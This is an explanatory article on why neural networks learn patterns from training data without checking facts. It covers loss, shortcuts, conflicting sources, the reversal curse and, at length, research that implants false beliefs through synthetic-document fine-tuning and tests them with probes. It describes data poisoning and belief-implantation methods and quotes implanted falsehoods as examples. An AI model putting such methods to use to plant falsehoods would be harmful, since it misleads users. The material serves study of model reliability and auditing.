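# How training data can mislead neural networks: what pattern learning does and does not check

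## What does it mean that a neural network learns patterns without checking facts?

A neural network is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or codes for the words of a sentence, and turns them into a prediction through layers of simple arithmetic. A training program sets the weights by running examples through the network, measuring how far each prediction is from the answer recorded in the example, and adjusting the weights to shrink the gap. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and programs that read X-rays run on neural networks.

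The statement that neural networks learn patterns without checking facts mainly describes the training procedure, which compares predictions with examples but doesn't check the examples against anything. People often infer more from it, such as that a chatbot is no more likely to make true statements than false ones, or that it could never check a claim. Those inferences need separate evidence.

### The loss, and what it leaves out

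Training lowers a number called the loss. After each batch of examples, the program calculates whether each weight should go up or down to reduce the loss, and moves it a small step in that direction. It repeats this many thousands of times.

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of text from the text before it. The pieces are tokens, each a word or part of one. At every position the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the loss adds up how improbable it found the tokens that actually came next:

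L = − Σ log p(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing to the sum. One that it gave a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), and one that it gave 0.01 adds 4.6. The formula contains only tokens and probabilities, so a sentence about the population of Paris enters the sum in the same way whether it comes from a census, a novel or a hoax. The loss reflects facts about the world only to the extent that the people who wrote the text recorded them accurately. Lowering the loss also amounts to finding a shorter code for the text, and *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) concludes from this that "models compress text, not reality".

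Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, and it uses very large amounts of text. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of data. Post-training covers everything developers do after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant, usually including fine-tuning on example conversations. All of these change the model's weights. The context is the text given to a model when it produces an answer, including the user's prompt and any web pages the system has fetched. A falsehood in the context can make that answer wrong, but it does not change the weights.

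### Seventy documents against thirty

Suppose that 100 documents are identical up to one point, where 70 continue with statement A and 30 with statement B, which contradicts A. If the model gives A the probability q, its average loss at that point is −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q). The loss is lowest where 0.7/q = 0.3/(1 − q), which gives q = 0.7.

| Probability given to A | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|
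| 99% | 1.39 |
| 90% | 0.76 |
| 70% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 3.23 |

The calculation doesn't depend on which statement is true. Even if B is true, a model that assigns B a probability of 99% has a loss of 3.23, and training will push it back towards 70/30. The 70% estimates how often documents say A, not how likely A is to be correct.

This example depends on the documents being identical up to one point. Conflicts between real sources are messier because the documents also differ in source, style and date, and a network can use those differences to predict which statement will follow.

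### Networks can fit labels that mean nothing

A well-known experiment on image classifiers demonstrated the same point more drastically. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so a picture of a cat might be labeled "truck". They then trained ordinary networks without changing any other setting.

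One of these networks, with about 1.6 million parameters, matched 100% of the random labels. It scored 9.78% on new pictures, about what guessing would score with ten categories. The same network trained on the true labels scored 85.75%. On ImageNet, a far larger collection, a network reproduced 95.20% of roughly a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Training took only a little longer than usual. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only some of the labels, the networks learned the patterns that remained and also memorized the corrupted labels.

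The finding that networks can fit random labels mattered to theorists because it undermined their usual explanation of why networks work on new data, which was that a network can express only fairly simple rules. A network that fits pure noise can evidently express very complicated ones. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) still treats it as a puzzle that the same networks generalize well on natural data. For the question of facts, the finding shows that a low training loss is no evidence that the labels are right. The test pictures exposed the failure only because their labels bore no relation to the random training labels. If the training and test sets had shared a systematic error, the network would have scored well on both.

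### Shortcuts

Even when the training labels are correct, a network can learn to predict them for the wrong reason. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard tests but fail under harder conditions, such as those of actual use. For example, a network may recognize cows on grass but miss a cow on a beach, because most of its training pictures of cows also showed grass and it could use the grass to predict the label.

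*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a well-documented case from medicine. The researchers trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. They measured performance by the AUC, which is the chance that a network ranks a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). The AUC was 0.931 on new images from the same two institutions but 0.815 on images from Indiana. Ranking patients only by institution, without using the images, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the Mount Sinai and NIH test images.

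That comparison alone would leave room for other explanations, not least because the Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases. But Zech and colleagues also built training sets that differed only in how they spread the disease between the two institutions. With pneumonia equally common in both, the AUC was 0.739 inside and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 inside and dropped to 0.641 in Indiana. The more the institution gave away, the more the network relied on it. A separate network, trained to name the institution, was right more than 99.9% of the time on images from these two, partly thanks to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture. (Retellings tend to credit the pneumonia network itself with spotting the token, which goes a little beyond what the study established.)

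The network went wrong by learning a pattern that was true of the data but was not a fact about lungs. Mount Sinai images did show pneumonia more often.

Language models take shortcuts too. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo-2, a family of open language models, on facts in which each kind of fact always came in its own sentence pattern. The models still gave the original answer 90 to 93% of the time when key words were replaced with their opposites, almost as often as with the original wording. In the largest model, accuracy fell from 94% to 40% when the same facts were put into a sentence pattern from another subject. Answers such as "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" were less typical, since the models gave the expected answer to such nonsense only 13 to 24% of the time.

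Many introductions illustrate shortcuts with the story of a military network that seemed to detect tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected versions of the story from several decades and found no original source. The versions contradict one another on whether the clue was the weather, the time of day or the way the film was developed. The story probably began with a speculative question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin asked at a conference in the 1960s. Gwern also corrects a similar popular story, about a classifier that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the pictures. That classifier existed, but its makers deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice.

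### Three claims under one phrase

"It learns patterns without checking facts" can mean that training contains no fact-checking step, that trained models have no tendency towards truth, or that they cannot check anything. Some of these claims have much stronger evidence than others.

Pretraining has no fact-checking step, almost by definition, because its loss measures only how well the model predicts the training text. Post-training does include some checks. Developers reward models for answers that match a stored solution or for code that passes a test, and human raters may look up facts when they grade answers. But a person or a separate program does this checking, and only for the questions that someone has chosen to cover.

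A language model with no grasp of meaning would still say mostly true things about a subject on which people write mostly true things. Whether training adds any preference for truth beyond that is an empirical question. The claim that models have no tendency towards truth therefore doesn't quite follow from the arguments that they lack a grasp of meaning or weren't designed to represent the world. People who make the claim often cite *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021), which argues that training text is "only form", and that a language model therefore strings together linguistic forms "without any reference to meaning". Hicks, Humphries and Slater, quoted in Illinois Tech's library guide *Hallucinations are inherent to AI*, similarly argue that language models are "not designed to represent the world at all".

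Krestnikov tested this by training small models on 5,000 mathematical problems, each of which appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. A model that only reproduced frequencies would split its probability evenly between the two. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment (86 million parameters) put 59.0% on the correct solution, while three smaller ones showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the models put between 43.5% and 48.8% on the correct solution, and the shortfall below half came from the length of the answers. Models did favor the correct solution over one false rule of a different design, for reasons that remain unclear. These were small models doing school mathematics, so the numbers should not be applied to commercial systems. Still, the claim that training creates no tendency to favor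 correct answers looks too strong. Models can modestly favor correct answers over inconsistent errors, though this preference mostly disappears when the errors follow a consistent rule.

The boldest of the three claims is that models cannot check anything. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of neural networks, argues for it in *Why DO large language models hallucinate?*, using a short biography of the American actor Harry Shearer that Google's AI Overviews had produced. The biography called Shearer British and gave his character in the film *This Is Spinal Tap* an invented name, David Stanhill instead of Derek Smalls. AI Overviews sits on top of a search engine, so the correct details were easy to find. Marcus concludes that such models never fact-check and understand their own output too shallowly to start. He argues that they lack a world model, an internal representation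 of how things are. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reports that he also said at an event that models told not to hallucinate "hallucinate anyway". In *Humans versus machines*, he proposes a differently built AI in which "facts are first-class citizens".

Scott Alexander disputes the premise about world models in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat contra Marcus on AI scaling*. He replies that people do not have tidy world models either. They have messy habits of thought that approximate one when they work well, so silly mistakes do not prove that a system lacks some special faculty. A network can also learn abilities that its loss does not explicitly measure. For example, the loss contains no arithmetic, but a network that can add will predict the end of a worked sum better than one that cannot, so training can favour it. The same might hold for spotting contradictions.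 Developers can add retrieval grounding, which fetches documents for the model to answer from, or verification, a separate step that tests a statement before anyone accepts it. The Shearer biography is good evidence that a system with sources at hand can fail to use them, but showing that such systems cannot check facts would take much more evidence. Marcus himself writes at one point only that language models on their own "may never be able to" check reliably.

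### Four ways to arrive at a false answer

A language model can give a wrong answer for different reasons, one of which is that it learned a falsehood from its training data. TruthfulQA, a 2022 set of test questions that Krestnikov cites, showed models repeating common misconceptions. In such cases training has worked as designed, and the error comes from the text. Researchers sometimes say that the model "believes" the falsehood, meaning that it tends to answer and reason as if the falsehood were true, without claiming that it has a mind.

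Or the model may invent something that appears in no document and state it as confidently as everything else. This is hallucination in the narrow sense, and David Stanhill is probably an example. Cleaner data would not eliminate it, since *Why language models hallucinate* argues that the pretraining objective produces errors even from error-free text. Some inventions contradict the prompt. The language model DeepSeek-V3, for example, answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

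A model can also learn the right answer but give a wrong one because of misleading input, such as a false web page in the context or a user who insists on a mistake. The input leaves the weights unchanged, and without it the model may well answer correctly. Data poisoning acts through the weights instead. Someone deliberately places chosen material in the training data to change what the model learns. The loss is calculated the same way for a planted falsehood as for an honest mistake, but an attacker can control the wording and number of the planted copies and make them all agree.

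It can be hard to tell whether a system invented an error or copied it. Marcus suggests that "British" appeared in Shearer's biography because words for entertainers often occur near that word, which would make the error an invention. It could equally have come from a single web page that had it wrong. To find out, a reader would need to search the training data or see a record of the pages the system fetched, and the reader of a search summary has neither.

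## What does a network learn when its training data disagree?

In the example of 70 documents against 30, a network could only reproduce the split. With real documents, it can also use clues such as their source, their style and how well they match the rest of the training data. Researchers have studied several of these clues separately, often by training models on invented facts, which the models could not already know.

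### Words that appear together

Frequency matters even without such clues. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, studied four open models, the largest being GPT-J with 6 billion parameters. All four were trained on the Pile, a public text collection, so the researchers could count how often two words appeared in the same document. When they had the models complete factual sentences, GPT-J completed "Bell Labs is owned by" with Google, although the owner is Nokia. Bell Labs appeared with Google in 5,167 documents and with Nokia in 1,744.

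In 38% of GPT-J's errors, the word it chose appeared with the subject more often than the correct word did. For facts whose correct answer almost never appeared with the subject, the share was 95%. This figure overstates the problem, because almost any wrong word is more common than a very rare right one. Stronger evidence is that the wrong answers to these questions appeared, on average, in about 26% of the documents that mentioned the subject, while the right answers appeared in about 1%. Kang and Choi also tried a rule that always picks, from a list of suitable answers, the word seen most often with the subject. It got about 60% right, as did GPT-J with the same list.

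These counts only track words, so they can include documents that mention Bell Labs and Google without claiming that one owns the other. A model can therefore make this kind of error even if no document contains it.

Larger models improved overall, but Kang and Choi found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 still did worse on rarer facts. They used the Pile as a stand-in for those models' training data. *Do LLMs Dream of Ontologies?* (2024) tested models on the identification codes of biological and medical terms. The more often a code appeared with its name on the web, the more accurately the models recalled it. Some models' wrong answers also tended towards common concepts, but GPT-4's did not, so this bias may not carry over to stronger models.

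When two claims directly compete, the share of the training text supporting each one strongly affects which the model prefers. In some of Krestnikov's experiments with small models and school mathematics, the false solutions all followed one consistent rule. When these made up 60% of the text, the models preferred the false solution in 72% of comparisons. When they made up 80%, the models preferred it in 90%.

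### Two sources and one question

Suppose that source A supplies 80% of the text on a subject and asserts claim X 90% of the time. Source B supplies the other 20% and asserts X only 10% of the time. Across all the text, the share of X is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

A model that ignored the source would do best by giving X a probability of 0.74 everywhere, for an average loss of 0.57 nats. A model that recognized the source and learned both habits would have an average loss of 0.33. Training therefore favors learning both habits if the text reveals the source, regardless of which source is right.

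What such a model answers depends on which source the question resembles:

| What the question suggests | Probability of source A | Probability given to X |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly source A | 100% | 0.90 |
| Nothing about the source | 80% | 0.74 |
| Wording four times as common in B as in A | 50% | 0.50 |
| Clearly source B | 0% | 0.10 |

In the third row, the wording exactly offsets A's larger volume, since 0.8 × 1 equals 0.2 × 4. If B is the careful source and X is false, the model has learned what B says but will usually repeat X when asked in neutral words. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will repeat X every time it is asked that way.

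### Sources that proved reliable

Besides imitating each source, a model might apply what it has learned about a source to new claims from that source. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) found evidence that it can in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*. They replaced the names of famous people with meaningless aliases, such as "xyz" for Cleopatra. They then fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about the aliases and on definitions of whom each alias stood for. Every definition began with one of two random strings, which stood in for sources. Definitions that began with one string always agreed with the questions and answers, while those that began with the other never did.

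A second round of training contained only definitions of new aliases, with no questions that could show which were right. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the new aliases better if their definitions carried the string that had been reliable in the first round. The difference was small, but it held across 20 runs and grew with model size. It disappeared when the strings in the first round were uninformative. When a string was reliable 95% of the time, the model took in false definitions from the usually reliable source more than true ones from the other source.

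When the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on definitions marked with a third string that it had never seen, a result that remains unexplained. They also used artificial data, and say that someone still needs to reproduce the effect with the kind of text real models train on.

In this experiment, a source counts as "reliable" if it agrees with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a source could therefore gain false support from widespread conspiracy theories or misunderstandings.

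Li, Cao and colleagues found a similar effect for style in *Formality is Favored* (2024). They invented 1,000 people and wrote contradictory biographies of each, five in newspaper style and five in the style of a novel. After fine-tuning on both, the model LLaMA-2-7B gave the newspaper version the higher probability in 63.9% of comparisons. The preference was about as strong when the test sentences were in the style of a novel, so the model was not just matching their style. It also favored correctly spelled biographies over misspelled ones in 59.5% of comparisons.

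Li and colleagues were able to remove the model's seemingly sensible preference for newspapers over novels. For some of the people, they added biographies in a neutral style, some repeating the details from the newspaper version and the rest repeating those from the novel version. They then tested the model on other people, for whom they had added no biographies. When the added biographies supported both versions equally, the preference disappeared. When nine supported the novels for every one that supported the newspapers, the model preferred novels. The researchers could even create a preference between issues of an invented newspaper, based on whether the volume number was above or below 1,000. The model therefore appears to favor whatever features have accompanied agreement elsewhere in the data. However, the researchers did this in fine-tuning and did not test whether pretraining produces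 the original preference in the same way.

Something similar happens when models read conflicting documents in their context. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found that 13 open models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media. Repeating the claim from the less credible source reversed this preference.

### Web addresses before documents

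Developers can make the source explicit during pretraining. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes a method that puts a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org" before each document for the first 90% of training. The last 10% omits this line so that the model also works without it. In the example above, the URL would identify the source as A or B before the first word of the document.

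The method can make training more efficient. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained with full web addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match the average score across nine tasks of a standard model trained on 100 billion. Labels for educational quality or for topic and format did not noticeably speed up training.

Source labels can also hurt performance. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested them on artificial languages, where the researchers controlled exactly how the texts differed. Models trained with labels did better when the prompt was long and worse when it was short. The proposed explanation is that the labels left the models less able to infer the type of text from a few words. Most people ask chatbots short questions without labels, though results from artificial languages may not carry over.

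Unlike a warning that a text is false, a web address identifies the source without indicating whether it is right. A model can use addresses to predict both a hoax site's claims and an encyclopedia's. Better scores on general tasks therefore don't show that including addresses in training data makes models more truthful.

### Speakers, and the history of TruthfulQA

Text that doesn't state its source still gives clues about who wrote it. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, suggest that models group together speakers who tend to be truthful, because their writing shares features. A model that associates a question with this group would then answer truthfully, even on a subject that many other people get wrong.

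They tested this with TruthfulQA, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans first released in 2021. Its questions concern common misconceptions, such as whether blood type influences personality. Researchers call a model's false answers to such questions imitative falsehoods, because the model is imitating what people often write. Larger models generally did worse on the test at the time. This made some sense, since a model that predicts human text better should also predict human mistakes better. But as Joshi and colleagues recount, a 2022 study by Jason Wei and others found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain size. The original result therefore applies to a range of early models, not to larger models in general.

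Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-following model, on true answers to some of the questions and tested it on others about unrelated facts. An automated judge rated 39% of its answers truthful before this training and 74% after. Training on false answers lowered the figure to 10%. Human raters were stricter but also found an increase after training on true answers, from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions did not help, so practice at answering questions cannot explain the gain. Since the facts in the training answers had no bearing on the test questions, Alpaca had probably learned many of the correct answers already and now gave them more often.

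Some of the gain may come from learning to answer "no", which is often right because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, as Joshi and colleagues point out. On a second collection of misconceptions, truthfulness rose only from 54% to 59%, which is within the margin of error, although training on false answers still lowered it to 31%.

A smaller experiment tested more directly whether speakers need to have something in common. The researchers invented arithmetic symbols, each with one true and one false meaning, and trained small models on equations from several named speakers. In one version, some speakers used the true meaning of almost every symbol and others used the false meaning. The models applied the true meaning for a truthful speaker even to a symbol this speaker had never used. In the other version, each of the main speakers was truthful about different symbols.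 The models again saw the true meaning of every symbol but showed no clear pattern. They gave false answers for the most truthful speaker because the most similar speaker was wrong about the new symbol.

### Do true statements have an advantage?

True statements describe the same world, so they tend to agree with one another. If a network learns when a bridge opened, it can also predict the bridge's age and the date of its centenary. Independent mistakes about the bridge do not help predict each other, so the network has to store each one separately. Lowering the loss amounts to finding a shorter code for the text, so training might favor the true statements because they compress better.

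One way to make this precise is the minimum description length principle, under which the best model M of some data D is the one that minimizes

L(M) + L(D | M)

L(M) is the length of the model's description, and L(D | M) is the length of the data given the model. A multiplication rule takes the same space to store whether it covers 50 problems or 5,000. If all 5,000 also appear with random errors, each error must be stored separately. But a false rule that produces all the errors needs to be stored only once, like the true rule. A false chronology that shifts every date by ten years would compress about as well as the real one, because the intervals between events would stay the same.

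Krestnikov's results partly fit this idea, since his largest model in the main experiment favored correct solutions over random errors but not over errors that followed one consistent rule. He also tested compression more directly, using false rules that stored 1, 4, 16 or 64 numbers. A longer rule takes more space to store, so the preference for correct solutions should have increased with the rule's length, but it did not. In models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share of the probability was 55.6%, 51.9%, 52.6% and 51.3%, respectively, where 50% means no preference. Krestnikov withdrew his earlier claim that the preference depends on the length of the false rule, and he now treats compression as the motivation for the experiments, not as a proven explanation of their results.

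The predictability of the errors mattered more. In models with between 418 million and 3.08 billion parameters, correct solutions had a share of about 55 to 57% when the errors were unpredictable. When a visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared, so that the model could learn the connection, the share fell to between 43% and 45%. It is unclear whether the models moved towards the false solutions or were just less confident in the correct ones. In a related test on Wikipedia paragraphs, Krestnikov replaced names consistently, changing every "France" to "Japan" and every "Paris" to "Tokyo". Models trained on an even mix of original and altered paragraphs did not favor the originals.

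A model's most likely answer is also often correct for a simpler reason, which is that the wrong answers in its training data differ from each other. Suppose 40% of documents give the right answer and the other 60% are split evenly between six wrong ones. A model that only reproduces these frequencies gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong one 0.1, so its most likely answer is correct. If the 60% all give the same wrong answer, that answer becomes the most likely. The model treats true and false answers the same way in both cases, so the result depends only on whether the errors are scattered.

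This effect can make models look better at filtering out falsehoods than they are. In another of Krestnikov's tests, models preferred the correct solution in 47% of comparisons when there was one false rule and 79% when there were two. The correct solution's share of the probability hardly changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Models preferred it more often because the second false rule split the remaining probability between two false answers.

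Scattered mistakes are common in everyday text, so the advantage is probably real in practice. But it offers little protection against a myth that many people repeat in the same form. Researchers who implant a false fact make it consistent in the same way, by writing many documents that all presuppose it.

### The reversal curse

The argument from agreement assumes that a network connects related facts, but a network sometimes fails to connect a fact even with its own reverse. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The largest model answered 96.7% of new questions correctly when they gave the description and asked for the name, as in training, but only 0.1% when they gave the name and asked for the description. For other facts that put the name first, it answered 50.0%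 correctly in the trained order and 0.0% in reverse. Adding paraphrases or showing other facts in both orders did not help.

In a second test, on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it named a parent 79% of the time. When they gave it those parents and asked for the child, it succeeded 33% of the time. For example, it could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but not Tom Cruise as her son. This test is less conclusive than the first because GPT-4's training data are not public and its developers may have trained it to avoid some questions about private individuals.

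Models can easily reverse a statement when the original sentence is in the context, so the failure does not come from a general inability to reverse statements. *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that a fair test needs a valid inverse, such as "is the child of" for "is the parent of", and that swapping two names is not always enough.

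The loss explains much of the problem. In the sentence "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", the loss measures how well the model predicts her name after seeing his, but not how well it would predict his name from hers. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves that when a simplified model is trained in only one direction, the weights needed for the reverse direction are zero, so the right answer scores no higher than any wrong one.

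Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that the reversal curse persists even after training on trillions of tokens. They attribute this to a few things appearing very often in text while most appear rarely. A rare fact may well appear in only one order. They also trained models on each text backwards, keeping names intact, which greatly improved performance on reversed questions.

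Changing the training objective can also help. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which is trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task where Llama scored 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's score by about 70 percentage points.

A model can get better at answering reversed questions without connecting the two directions of a fact. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) compared training methods that fill in missing words and found that they succeed only when training makes the model predict the name that a reversed question asks for. Internal activations suggested that the models stored the two directions as separate entries. If so, a model could learn from one document that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother and from another that her only child is someone else, and fit both without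 the contradiction raising its loss.

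## Can a false fact be trained into a network, and how firmly does it hold?

The reversal curse shows that a model can learn a sentence without connecting it to anything else, so getting a model to reason from a falsehood takes more than repeating one sentence. Safety researchers sometimes want a model to reason from a falsehood, for example to replace dangerous knowledge with plausible errors or to build models with a known fault for testing auditing methods. Their usual technique is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains an existing model on thousands of machine-written documents that all presuppose the falsehood. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested how deep the resulting beliefs go.

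### Forty thousand documents about hot ovens

One of the falsehoods is that professional bakers make cakes with frozen butter and a quarter cup of vanilla extract, and bake them at 450°F (about 230°C) instead of the usual 350°F (about 175°C).

The researchers started from a several-paragraph description of a world in which the falsehood is true. Its background, supporting reasons and consequences make the claim more believable and answer questions that the claim alone would leave open. For instance, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, someone would have to decide whether a year still had the same length.

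A language model then listed kinds of documents that could mention the fact, such as textbooks, news articles and academic papers. It generated ideas for individual documents of each kind, wrote them, and then criticized and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, or 20 million tokens, and cost roughly $80 per fact.

Slocum and colleagues mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web texts and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B, an open model that had already been post-trained, on the mixture. They used the same next-token loss as in pretraining. They trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those, leaving the original ones unchanged.

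The researchers also began each synthetic document with a short marker, which they excluded from the loss. Without the marker and the web texts, models often mentioned the implanted fact in answers to distantly related questions. In one illustration, a model giving advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy brings up Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS about which the researchers had implanted false trial results.

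They did this for 24 facts, usually one per model, and grouped the facts by how strongly the model's earlier training contradicted them:

| Class | Facts | Example | Earlier training |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the cutoff | 5 | The December 2024 uprising against Syria's Assad regime failed | Ends before the event |
| Before the cutoff | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from their constitution in 2022 | Contains the real outcome |
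| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Contradicts the claim on closer inspection |
| Egregious | 9 | Cakes should bake at 450°F | Plainly contradicts the claim |

The cutoff is the date when a model's training data end. The egregious class covers a wide range of claims, including the cake recipe, the claim that the answer to 2 + 2 depends on where you are, and the claim that the Berlin Wall was a fiction invented by Western intelligence services.

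### Using the fact without being asked about it

A model might answer "450°F" when someone asks for the right temperature and still use 350°F everywhere else. Slocum and colleagues therefore gave the model tasks that depended on the temperature but didn't ask for it. They requested a program to control a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false account or the true one. The scores exclude ambiguous answers.

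The researchers compared document training with prompting and direct editing, which take less computation. For prompting, they had a language model write 20 persuasive system prompts (instructions placed before a conversation) and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which treats a fact as a link between a subject and an object. It finds where the model stores the link and changes the weights there, so that "the optimal temperature for cake baking" is linked to 450°F.

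Document training and prompting both worked well on these tasks, except that egregious facts often did not affect practical work such as writing code. Some false facts changed answers on distantly related topics. A model trained on the false law of gravity changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Another model was trained on the false claim that financial traders unconsciously favor prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked about the curriculum of a finance degree, it recommended courses in psychology and neuroscience and cited the invented researcher behind the theory. The models also expressed these beliefs in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean, although all the training documents were in English.

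AlphaEdit did poorly throughout, sometimes implanting one aspect of a fact without the rest. The comparison puts it at a disadvantage, because its developers built it for single links and the researchers had to break several paragraphs into many short edits. But making more edits for each claim did not consistently help.

### Holding up under challenge

When the researchers challenged the models, the false fact held more firmly if it had been trained in through documents than if it had only been given in a prompt. Kansas voters rejected the abortion amendment, with 59% against, but a model trained on the false documents answered that it had passed by 52% to 48%. It gave the same answer after the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Under the same instruction, a model that had only been prompted with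 the false account went back to the real result.

In general, the instruction lowered belief only slightly in models trained on documents, but substantially in prompted models. In another test, a second language model spent four turns pointing out contradictions. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models mostly kept it and defended it with details from the invented account. When asked to find the error in a passage that repeated their implanted fact, the trained models usually failed, except with the least plausible facts.

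To test whether the trained models were only pretending to accept the false facts, Slocum and colleagues told a model without that training to pretend the facts were true. This model gave the false answers to ordinary questions but often dropped them when told to examine its reasoning. In scenarios where a wrong answer would cause real harm, it also dropped many of them, while the trained models kept more of theirs.

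This makes simple pretending unlikely, but *belief* may still be too simple a word. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that beliefs implanted in this way may still be role-play or depend on the context. The gravity model showed such dependence when it used the inverse-cube law to solve physics problems but could identify the law as false when asked to criticize a text that stated it.

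Evidence in the context had a much larger effect than argument. When a simulated web search returned the complete true account, the trained models gave up many of their false answers. But untrained models moved about as far towards the falsehood when the search returned the false account. Both kinds of model tended to follow whatever the search returned, so the trained models had probably not recognized the truth.

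### Longer reasoning

A model that reasons before it answers might notice that a false fact conflicts with other things it has learned. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, which was trained to write out its reasoning first. They implanted six false facts, including the cake temperature. They then varied how much the model reasoned by asking for up to 30 steps, asking for increasingly rigorous analysis, telling it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day, and fixing the number of reasoning tokens. Each time, they also told it to look for contradictions and question its own knowledge.

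None of this consistently reduced belief. In one answer about cakes, the model mentioned that 350°F was common advice, compared it with 450°F, and chose 450°F, the false figure. The model switched between the true and false claims during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. These switches were usually to the true claim when the false one was egregious, but to the false claim when it was more plausible.

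The experiment stopped at about 1,200 reasoning tokens, a small number by the standards of newer systems, because the model then began to repeat itself. The researchers also suspect that current training gives reasoning models no incentive to question firmly held beliefs. If so, the result reflects how reasoning models worked in 2025 more than what reasoning could do.

### Why one probe was fooled and another wasn't

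The researchers also tested the models with probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a property, such as truth, from a network's internal activations. They trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 true and false statements about what kind of thing something is, such as a company or a plant, and then applied it to the implanted facts. An implanted fact counted as a success if the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false. Most facts outside the egregious class met this standard.

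This is weaker evidence of belief than it seems, because the probe gave similar results for facts that appeared only in the prompt. Models often abandoned those facts as soon as someone challenged them.

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues checked whether any single direction in the activations could separate implanted falsehoods from truths. They trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on documents about 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts they had not trained it on. They fitted a probe to 59 of these 60 facts and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each fact. They included the implanted true facts to keep the probe from simply detecting anything that came from synthetic documents.

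A simplified example shows how the two probes can disagree. Suppose that activations have only two coordinates, with ordinary truths at (1, 0), ordinary falsehoods at (−1, 0) and implanted falsehoods at (1, 1). An ordinary probe trains on statements that all have 0 as their second coordinate, so it relies on the first and classifies the implanted falsehoods as true. If a probe's training examples include some implanted falsehoods labeled false, it can learn the rule

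x − 2y > 0

which classifies all three groups correctly.

The stricter probe detected most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false facts dated after the cutoff and three of the five dated before it, so even this probe did not distinguish the most plausible falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

Part of what the probe detected in the others may have been the style of the synthetic documents rather than disbelief, since those documents contained far more words of surprise than ordinary web text does. When the researchers broke the probe down into more interpretable features, some responded to false statements and conspiracy theories, as one would expect, but others responded to hypothetical scenarios or to things that are normal and conventional.

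### What mattered in the documents

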